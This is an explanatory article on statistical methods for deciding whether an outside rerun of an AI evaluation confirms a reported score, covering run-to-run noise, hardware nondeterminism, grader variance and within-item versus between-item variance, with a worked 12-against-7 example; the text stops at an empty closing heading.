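# Statistical criteria for deciding whether an independent rerun of an AI evaluation confirms the reported score

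## What is compared when an AI evaluation is run again?

An AI evaluation is a set of questions or tasks used to measure what an AI model can do. Developers publish evaluation scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and safety researchers rely on them. Sometimes an outside evaluator, such as a government institute or an independent testing firm, runs the same evaluation again to check the developer's score. The two scores rarely match exactly, and part of the gap may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that evaluations are experiments, but that the literature on them has largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. That knowledge applies to deciding whether a rerun confirms a reported score.

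### Items, attempts and runs

An evaluation has n items, each a question or task, and the model makes K attempts at each item. A run is one pass over all the items. The score is usually the percentage of attempts that succeed. A rerun is a new execution of the evaluation by someone other than the party that reported the score, intended to use the same model and setup. The discrepancy is the rerun score minus the reported score, in percentage points.

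Unlike ordinary software, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so it may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unlucky draw early in a calculation can make the later steps wrong.

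Evaluators can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. Some variation remains even then, according to *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One cause is batching, in which a provider processes many customers' requests together. The grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the tiny rounding difference that results can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software takes. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of research on this instability, also lists randomness in the task environment and in the evaluation procedure. For example, a website may load slowly during one attempt, or a second model acting as grader may mark the same answer differently on another day.

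The per-item success probability, p, is the chance that the model solves a given item on one attempt under fixed settings. A single run's score does not show these probabilities. Two models can both average 30% on 40 items but vary differently between runs. If one solves the same 12 items every time, all its runs score 12. If the other has a 30% chance on every item, about a quarter of its runs score below 9 or above 15. Researchers at Princeton drew the same contrast in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote that ordinary accuracy figures do not distinguish an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks from one that fails on different tasks each run. In their tests, which covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, the same agent frequently got different outcomes on the same task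 under identical conditions.

### Same setup, changed setup, fresh items

People use "rerun" and "replication" for at least three different exercises, and a gap between two scores means something different in each.

In a same-setup rerun, the evaluator uses the same items, model version, prompts, sampling settings, reasoning limit, tools and grading as the developer. If the developer correctly reported the score from an ordinary run, the true discrepancy is zero and any observed gap is due to chance.

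In a changed-setup rerun, the items stay the same but some of the evaluation conditions differ. The two parties then estimate different quantities, so the true discrepancy may be large even when both have done their work correctly.

A fresh-item rerun uses new items of the same type. It is the right way to test whether a model does well only on the published questions, perhaps because they leaked into its training data. But the score may also change because the new items are, by chance, harder or easier. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, the model's expected score on exactly the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of items that the test is taken to represent. Miller treats the questions as draws from a larger, unseen pool, an approach that suits a fresh-item rerun better than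 a check on one published number.

The criteria in this reference are mainly for same-setup reruns. An evaluator may intend to run one but change the setup without knowing it. The International Network cautions that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save money. It therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the relevant settings. Unless this record exists for both the original evaluation and the rerun, evaluators can only assume that the setups match.

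### Twelve solved against seven

This report uses the following example throughout. A test has 40 items, and the model gets one attempt at each. The developer reports that the model solved 12, or 30%. An outside evaluator reruns the test, intending to use the same setup, and finds that the model solved 7, or 17.5%. The discrepancy, which is the rerun score minus the reported score, is −12.5 percentage points. The question is whether the rerun confirms the reported score.

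Five statistical terms are needed to answer. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value that the score would average out to over many repetitions. The simplest formula takes the proportion solved, multiplies it by the proportion failed, divides by the number of items and takes the square root. For the developer's score that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 7.2 points. For the evaluator's it is 6.0 points. Both runs contain luck, so the standard error of the discrepancy is larger than either: √(7.2² + 6.0²), or 9.4 points. (This formula fits a model with the same chance on every item. For the model that always solves the same 12 items, the true run-to-run standard error would be zero, and a rerun score of 7 would be proof that something had changed. Which formula suits a rerun on the same items is therefore a real question, and the figures here are a first approximation.)

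A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For the discrepancy, it runs from −30.9 to +5.9 points.

The p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true discrepancy were zero. Here it is about 0.18, so two runs of an unchanged model under unchanged conditions would differ by this much or more about 18% of the time. The p-value is easily misread as the probability that the developer's report is sound.

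The false alarm rate is the share of sound reports that an evaluator would flag. By convention, researchers often accept a rate of 5%, so they flag a discrepancy only when the p-value falls below 0.05, and they would not flag this report.

Power is the chance that the rule detects a discrepancy that really exists. Suppose the model's true success rate was 30% when the developer ran the evaluation and 17.5% when the evaluator reran it. With 40 items and one attempt at each, the 5% rule would detect that drop only about 26% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" between 12 and 7 successes is therefore very weak evidence that the two parties agree, since the test would probably give the same result even if the true rates differed by this much.

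### Three verdicts

No finite amount of data can show that a true discrepancy is exactly zero, so an evaluator who wants to confirm a score has to state beforehand which range of differences is too small to matter. This range is called the tolerance band. Its width is a practical judgement that depends on what the score is for, though some projects fix one in advance. For example, inspect_evals, an open collection of ready-made evaluations, uses plus or minus 5%.

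A rerun confirms the report if the data show that the true discrepancy lies inside the band, and contradicts it if they show that the true discrepancy lies outside. If the data show neither, the rerun is inconclusive.

With a band of plus or minus 5 points, the rerun in the 40-item example is inconclusive on this first calculation. The interval from −30.9 to +5.9 covers the whole band and extends far below it, so the result is compatible with perfect agreement and also with a true success rate far below the reported one. If the test had 1,000 items and the same percentages, with 300 solved in the report and 175 in the rerun, the interval would shrink to between −16.2 and −8.8 points. That is entirely outside the band, so the rerun would contradict the report. If the evaluator had instead found 295 solved, the interval would run from −4.5 to +3.5, entirely inside the band, and the rerun would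 confirm the report.

The 40-item and 295-item cases would both count as "no significant difference" under the usual 5% rule. If an evaluator reports only that phrase, readers cannot tell whether the rerun showed agreement or was too small to detect a difference.

### A real difference can have several causes

When a rerun contradicts a reported score, the contradiction alone does not explain why the scores differ. One possible cause is the harness, the software around a model that controls what tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize recently reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark ARC Prize maintains, made up of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes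 it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

The two headline scores were also measured at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% came at the maximum setting and the 99.9% at a lower one called "high". The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both were measured at the maximum setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% when both were measured at "low".

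Luck is not a credible explanation for this gap. OpenAI explains that ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the model's efficiency in actions with a human baseline rather than counting items solved, so the simple standard error formula does not apply, but a cruder check is enough. ARC Prize tested six levels of effort, and the Provider Adapter scored higher at every one, by between 36 and 80 points. If the harness made no difference, each level would be equally likely to favour either harness, and all six would favour the same one only about 3% of the time. The size of the gaps makes luck even less plausible.

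The cause is known in this case because ARC Prize ran both versions itself and labelled them. OpenAI had already described the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

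Suppose, though, that a developer had published only the 99.9%, without naming the harness, and an outside evaluator had then obtained 62.7% with the standard one. The evaluator could rule out luck, but could not tell from the two numbers alone whether the developer had used a better harness, the evaluator's copy of the model was faulty, or the developer had misreported the result. The evaluator could separate those explanations only by examining settings and logs, or by rerunning the test with one condition changed at a time. Readers have the same problem when scores circulate without their conditions. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Sol figure came from the standard harness.

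### What official guidance asks for

There is little official guidance on when two scores agree. The most direct statement comes from a July document by the International Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the document as the Network's first best practice guidance. In the document, the Network warns that evaluators may unknowingly test a degraded copy of a model. It tells them to check on an exploratory set of items that results are "broadly consistent with developer-reported scores" or with other published evaluations, and to investigate "substantial discrepancies". It gives no number for either phrase and no statistical test.

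The Network also suggests a very small exploratory set, with 2 to 5 items as a starting point. With 5 items, a model that has a 30% chance on each will solve none of them 17% of the time, and a model with a 17.5% chance will solve none 38% of the time, so a score of zero would hardly help an evaluator tell the two apart. The Network proposes this step to catch a broken setup, and five transcripts may well be enough to reveal a badly broken one. It also recommends several things that a proper comparison would need, including repeated attempts at each item, standard errors or confidence intervals, and a power calculation when choosing the number of items. But the document's stated scope excludes interpreting results and evaluating agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps.

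NIST's guidance is less settled. NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. No final version seems to have followed, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. The Princeton researchers' comments give a fair idea of its statistical content. The draft includes a practice on quantifying uncertainty, which names two sources of variation that add together: the randomness of the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also cautions that the analysis may not account for differences in prompt format or task environment. This helps an evaluator attach an error bar to one score, but the Princeton researchers mention no criterion for judging a second party's score against the first.

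According to the Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as well as internally and externally valid, in the third appendix to its safety and security chapter. The Network does not say how close a second result must be to count as a reproduction, so an evaluator with results of 12 and 7 would still have to choose a band and a test.

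## How much does a score move when nothing has changed?

An evaluator can measure run-to-run noise directly by repeating an unchanged evaluation many times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 items in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They ran each of three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two harnesses and at two temperatures, zero and the value the model's developers suggest. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations gave 60,000 attempts.

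### Ten runs of the same agent

Across ten runs of each configuration, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in the simpler harness at its suggested temperature, but someone who ran it only once could have reported a score as low as 28.8% or as high as 32.4%.

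The standard deviation is better for judging a rerun than the gap between best and worst, because that gap grows as people add runs. The discrepancy between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.1 points at the median. If scores follow a bell curve, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty. Bjarnason and colleagues checked the bell-curve assumption, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed. For the noisiest configuration, the threshold is 5.0 points. It is therefore not unusual for an outside evaluator's single run to score three points below the developer's. Bjarnason and colleagues also point out that a new model that beats its predecessor by two or three points may just have had a lucky run.

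These figures apply to a test with 500 items, and a 40-item test would be several times noisier. The simple formula from the 12-against-7 example gives larger figures. For a score of 31.4% on 500 items, it gives 2.1 points, about twice the 1.0 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The formula overstates the noise here because real agents solve some items nearly every time and others almost never.

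Even so, many items can switch between solved and unsolved across attempts while the total stays fairly steady. In the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of items per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so about 37% of items had mixed results. Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% in the simpler harness, had mixed results on about 27%.

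The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only one benchmark and three models well behind the frontier. Both harnesses also kept the agent's full history. Many commercial agents condense their history as they run, which may add noise that this experiment could not detect.

### How a small difference in wording becomes a failure

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared transcripts of repeated attempts token by token, and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at the suggested temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. After that point, the model is continuing a different text, so all its later probabilities shift.

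One of their examples asks for a change to the Paginator in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The Paginator divides long lists into pages, and the change would let a program loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted the item twice at temperature zero and produced the same 93 tokens both times. One attempt then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other attempt continued "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the item.

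### Why temperature zero leaves noise behind

Both of those attempts ran at temperature zero. In the SWE-Bench-Verified experiment, the standard deviations at that setting ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and in all six pairings they were at least as high as at the suggested temperature. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler harness, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so that rise could be chance, but the results show no sign of the greater repeatability that people often expect from temperature zero.

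The noise begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1.0 again.

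Rounding alone would not make results vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order, and under constant conditions it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) and gets exactly the same result each time. But the batch size varies with how many customers are sending requests, and the software uses different calculation routines for different sizes. Willison (2025), quoting the company's analysis, gives this varying load as the main reason nearly all commercial services are unpredictable at temperature zero.

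Changing the type of GPU can also change a model's output, because different types use different routines and round differently inside their matrix units. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small open-weight models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of the problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Repeated runs on the same type sometimes differed too, because the make-up of the batches varied. They differed in 6% to 25% of comparisons for ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and in none for the other two.

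Yuan and colleagues show a near-tie in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another hardware configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

Near-ties are rare, but long answers contain many tokens. If rounding changes the chosen token with probability p at each step, an answer of L tokens changes somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L, the formula that Cooper and colleagues use. If p is one in a thousand, a 100-token answer changes about 10% of the time and a 5,000-token answer more than 99% of the time. Rounding is therefore most likely to change the output of models that reason at length and agents that take many steps.

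Different text can still lead to the same answer, so the effect on scores has to be measured separately. Yuan and colleagues did this at temperature zero by running four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scores on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. This is about the most the simple formula can give for 30 items, which happens when the model has a 50% chance on each. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.0 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500.

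An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can therefore remove most of this noise, though the model will run slower or use more memory. Evaluators usually can't control the hardware or the arithmetic when they use a model through a provider.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the evaluation measures. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its suggested temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero hoping for a steadier comparison would have turned a same-setup rerun into a changed-setup one, with a true discrepancy of about 11 points.

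### Short replies vary much less

Some evaluations are far steadier. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three commercially hosted models on 150 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model must answer a request by calling the right software functions with the right inputs. They ran the test ten times at temperature zero.

| Model | Items whose outcome ever changed | Standard deviation of the score |
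|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 | 0.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 | 0.8 points |

The likely explanation is that each item needs only one short, structured reply, so there are few chances for a near-tie and no later steps for an early difference to affect. A three-point discrepancy would be ordinary for a coding agent on 500 items, but here, on fewer than a third as many, it would strongly suggest that something had changed.

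Chen and colleagues also reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a general instruction to use the tools provided. They report that this caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as plain reruns. That comparison is misleading because it sets the spread of differences on single items against the spread of whole scores, each of which averages 150 items. Dividing the single-item figures by √150 puts both on the same scale and lowers the ratio to between about 0.9 and 4.7. On this evidence, small changes of wording add about as much noise as a rerun, or a few times more, so they still deserve attention.

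### Retests of commercial models

An October study provides a small retest of models closer to the frontier. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 commercial models engineering problems, half of them physically impossible. One type describes a disk that spins faster than the speed at which it would burst. The correct response is to reject the problem instead of reporting an answer.

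Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 impossible disks. When Yang and Wang ran the same items again two days later, it rejected 8. The totals differed by one, but seven verdicts changed, four from rejected to accepted and three from accepted to rejected. The two runs agreed on only 11 of the 18 disks, compared with about nine expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

The noise was concentrated in those items. Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both runs on 19 of 20 impossible beams, nearly all of which it accepted. Neither Opus 5 nor Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected any solvable problem in either run. Outcomes vary most on items where the model's chance of success is near 50%, so one model can be very consistent on part of a test and close to random on another.

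A third run of the disks with the same prompt, nine days after the first, is harder to interpret. Opus 5 rejected 13 of 18 this time, and Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, rose from 12 to 17. A simple exact test, which ignores that the runs used the same items, gives p-values of about 0.3 and 0.09, so chance could account for either rise. But the providers may also have changed the models without renaming them. Yang and Wang could not rule this out because they had not recorded dated model versions. An outside evaluator who reruns a test weeks after a model's release has the same problem unless the provider offers a fixed version.

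Time limits and server errors can move a score as well. Yang and Wang stopped each call after 45 minutes and counted an unanswered impossible problem as a miss. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams, accepted 2 and gave no answer to the other 15. Ten of those 15 calls reached the time limit and five ended in repeated software errors. A second laboratory with a faster connection, a longer limit or a different rule for unanswered calls could report a very different score for the same model.

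More accurate models will not necessarily have more stable scores. Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times and report that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Overall reliability, which in their measure includes consistency between runs, improved only marginally.

### The grader adds noise of its own

None of the spreads above includes noise from a model-based grader. Automated tests check the coding items, an exact comparison checks the function calls, and fixed rules grade the engineering problems. Many other evaluations, especially of open-ended answers, use a second model to judge the reply.

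*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how consistently graders score the same machine-learning research proposals when they grade them again. Each grader's agreement with its own earlier scores was high but not perfect, between 0.86 and 0.93 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a 40-item test with pass-or-fail grading, one changed grade moves the score by 2.5 percentage points.

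Replacing the grader with a newer version can distort scores much more. The move from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 made scores more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. After the move from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the grader gave 93% of the proposals an identical score. Zhang and Yang studied proposals on a graded scale, so their figures do not translate directly into points on a pass-or-fail benchmark, but they show that a "same-setup" rerun has to keep the grader's version fixed as well as the model's. An evaluator can also isolate the grader's noise without rerunning the model, by grading one set of stored transcripts twice.

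### What a second laboratory shares with the first

How a source of variation affects the discrepancy depends on whether both laboratories are exposed to it in the same way.

| Source of variation | Does the second laboratory share it? | Effect on the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Yes, if it uses the same items | Cancels out |
| Mistakes in the answer key | Yes, if it uses the same key | Mostly cancels out |
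| Random draws of tokens | No | Averages out over many attempts |
| Server load and batch size | No | Mostly averages out over many attempts |
| GPU type and number format | Only with matching hardware and settings | Can shift every run in one laboratory |
| Timing of tools and networks | No | Averages out, unless one laboratory's systems are slower |
| Time limits and rules for failed calls | Only if it copies them | Can shift every run in one laboratory |
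| Text that the software inserts, such as the date | Only if both fix it | Can shift every run in one laboratory |
| Randomness in a model-based grader | No | Averages out over many gradings |
| Version of the model or the grader | Only if both use a fixed version | Can shift every run in one laboratory |

The current date is an easily missed source of variation. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts it into the prompt. When their runs extended past midnight, identical configurations received different prompts, and for that reason alone the model produced different text on up to 37.6% of problems. They had to fix the date before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

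Extra attempts reduce only the noise that varies from run to run, not a difference that affects every run in one laboratory. An evaluator who repeats the test on a single machine may not see such a difference at all. In the GPU experiment, repeated runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on one type of GPU gave identical text for every AIME problem, but for every problem the text differed between at least two GPU types. An evaluator who estimated the noise from those repeats would have put it at zero and taken any gap from the developer's score as proof that something was wrong with the report.

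## Which standard error applies when the same items are run again?

The first calculation for 12 against 7 gave a standard error of 9.4 points for the discrepancy. It used the formula that developers normally apply to a published score, which includes variation from the choice of items. A rerun on the same items doesn't have that variation, so its standard error is smaller, by an amount that depends on how consistently the model solves each item.

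### The two parts of a score's variance

The variance of a score is the square of its standard error. The variances of independent sources of luck add up, so Miller splits the variance of an evaluation score into two parts. He writes the result of one attempt at an item as p + e, where p is the model's probability of success on that item and e is the luck of the attempt, which averages zero. On a pass-or-fail item, the variance of e is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always solves or always fails the item and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.

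Averaging p(1 − p) over the items gives the within-item variance, v. The between-item variance, b, measures how much the success probabilities differ from one item to another. The two add up to P(1 − P), where P is the average success probability, because v is P minus the average of p², and b is the average of p² minus P².

For a model that averages 30%, the total is therefore always 0.21, but it can split between b and v in any proportion. Of the two models compared earlier, the one that solves the same 12 items every time has a b of 0.21 and a v of zero, and the one with a 30% chance on every item has a b of zero and a v of 0.21. Real models fall in between. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, reports five identical runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on the other 16, so most of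 its within-item variance came from those 16 cases.

If the items are a random sample from a larger pool, as Miller assumes, a score from n items with K attempts at each has the variance

(b + v/K) / n

With one attempt per item, the variance is P(1 − P)/n, and its square root is the simple formula from the first calculation. Extra attempts shrink only the part of the variance that comes from v. In one of Miller's examples, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1/12 and v is 1/6. A second attempt at each item cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

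### What cancels in a rerun

Suppose the developer and the evaluator each make one attempt at the same item with the same setup. The developer's result is p plus some luck, and the evaluator's result is the same p plus new luck. When the evaluator subtracts one from the other, p disappears. It makes no difference whether the test happened to contain hard items or easy ones, because both parties faced the same ones. If the developer makes K₁ attempts per item and the evaluator K₂, the discrepancy has the variance

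v × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂) / n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives a variance of 2v/n when each run attempts each item once. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same items gives the same result when both runs use the same model and setup, because the term for how differently the two models' success probabilities vary across items is then zero.

Because the standard error of the discrepancy does not include b, the parties can make the comparison as precise as their budgets allow by running more attempts per item. For 40 items with Miller's even spread of success probabilities, the usual standard error of a single score is 7.9 points with one attempt per item and 5.0 with ten, and it never falls below 4.6. The standard error of the discrepancy is 9.1 points when both parties make one attempt per item and 2.9 when both make ten, and it approaches zero as the number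 of attempts grows.

The between-item variance cancels only if the setup is the same as well as the items. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied results from 22 agent benchmarks and found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves even when its overall score does not improve. When that happens, the success probabilities of individual items differ between the original run and the rerun, so part of the between-item variance remains in the difference between the two scores.

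Wang objects to error bars that leave out the choice of items. He argues that most people who read a score care about the underlying ability, so the error bar has to allow for the different questions the test might have contained. He therefore calls the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench incorrect. Terminal-Bench is a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents. In one of his examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. The second model is not reliably better, since another 100 questions could easily have reversed the order.

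That argument is sound for comparing abilities but not for checking a published score. The claim being tested is that this model, in this setup, scores 30% on these 40 items, and how the model would do on other items does not affect whether that is true.

### Twelve against seven, calculated both ways

The first calculation treated the two runs as independent samples of items. The 12.5-point discrepancy is 1.3 times its standard error of 9.4 points. This ratio is called z, and the 5% rule flags a discrepancy only when z is above 1.96.

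If the items stay fixed and v is 0.08, the variance is 2 × 0.08 / 40, or 0.004, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points and a z of 2.0. The same two totals now fall just on the other side of the threshold. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of v, which can be at most about 0.18 when the two scores average 23.75%.

| Within-item variance v | Standard error (points) | z | p-value | 95% interval for the discrepancy |
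|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (every item equally hard) | 9.5 | 1.3 | 0.19 | −31.1 to +6.1 |
| 0.11 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 0.09 | −27.0 to +2.0 |
| 0.08 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.048 | −24.9 to −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.005 | −21.3 to −3.7 |
| 0.02 | 3.2 | 4.0 | below 0.001 | −18.7 to −6.3 |

With a tolerance band of plus or minus 5 points, the rerun is inconclusive in the first four rows and contradicts the report in the last. The verdict changes at a v of about 0.03, but neither party can learn v from its own single attempt at each item. The developer's 12 out of 40 is compatible with any v from zero to 0.21. The intervals also rely on a bell-curve approximation that is rough for 40 items, especially when v is small.

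The first row is the worst case. As long as the attempts are independent, the usual formula never understates the noise in a same-setup rerun, so an evaluator who uses it will not wrongly accuse developers more often than the stated false alarm rate. However, it also produces many inconclusive results, because an interval that is too wide makes it harder both to contradict a false report and to confirm a true one.

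### How to find v

An evaluator can estimate v by running the test twice with the same setup and halving the share of items whose outcome changes. A v of 0.08 therefore means that about 16% of outcomes change, or six or seven items out of 40. With K attempts per item, the evaluator takes the share f of successes on each item, averages f(1 − f) over the items and multiplies by K/(K − 1). The last step is needed because the outcomes of a few attempts at an item vary less, on average, than the item's true success probability implies.

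Item-level results give a much more precise estimate of run-to-run noise than the variation in total scores does. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 items, each solved half the time, the estimate from the totals has about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate, so its typical error is about 22 times as large. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that, for the full distribution of success probabilities, a statistical model fitted to five attempts per task closely matched a reference based on 80.

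Wang offers a rule of thumb for when nobody has repeated the test. Across many evaluations, he found that success probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, in a pattern described by a beta distribution. If they follow exactly the distribution he proposes, v is half of P(1 − P), and the standard error of the difference between two single runs equals the usual standard error of one score.

The run-to-run noise measured on coding agents provides a check. For a single run, the fixed-item variance is v/n. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items, which implies a v of about 0.11 (500 × 0.015²). Their lowest and highest values, 0.7 and 1.8 points, imply about 0.02 and 0.16. Wang's rule, which requires only the average scores, predicts a typical standard deviation of 1.39 points across all twelve of the configurations Bjarnason and colleagues measured.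 The measured value, averaged in the same way, is 1.37. Predictions for single configurations are off by up to 40%, though much of that is because ten runs give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation.

For the 40-item example, the rule gives a v of about 0.09, a z of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.06. The p-value is too close to the threshold to be conclusive, given how much individual cases can differ from the rule.

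The rule also fails badly on some kinds of test. In the function-calling evaluation with short replies, the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on 150 items imply v between 0.0006 and 0.01. For the small reasoning model on the 30 competition problems, v was about 0.25. Since v can differ several hundredfold between evaluations, an evaluator should measure it on the test being rerun whenever the verdict depends on v.

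### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, draws the same distinction. In it, Keller and colleagues separate benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and show that each needs its own error bar. They evaluated 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions).

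The most common method averages the results over all n items and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that this "simple average" method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the intervals are too wide, and in the GPQA-Diamond results they are much wider than those from a valid method. This is because the simple average method includes b, the luck of which items the test contains, which doesn't apply when the question is about exactly these items, as in a rerun. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

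Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks in the summary also show that the score alone does not determine v. Average scores were nearly the same, about 83%, on "Penguins in a Table", which asks word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another in difficulty. With equal numbers of items, the simple formula would give both tasks about the same standard error, but scores on "Formal Fallacies" would vary more in a rerun.

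Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model as an alternative to plain averages. It expresses the chance of success in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero and which has no upper or lower limit. The AI model's ability and the item's difficulty are added together on this scale, and the difficulties are treated as draws from a bell curve. Fitting the mixed model to all the results produces estimates of the AI model's ability, each item's difficulty, and the between-item and within-item parts of the variance.

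This method gives a narrower interval for generalized accuracy but requires assumptions about the form of the data. NIST notes that evaluators can partly check those assumptions, and that the check may expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. An evaluator does not need this method to get a valid standard error for a same-setup rerun, because the item difficulties cancel whatever their distribution. Its variance split could still be a useful source for v.

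### Why pooling all the attempts goes wrong

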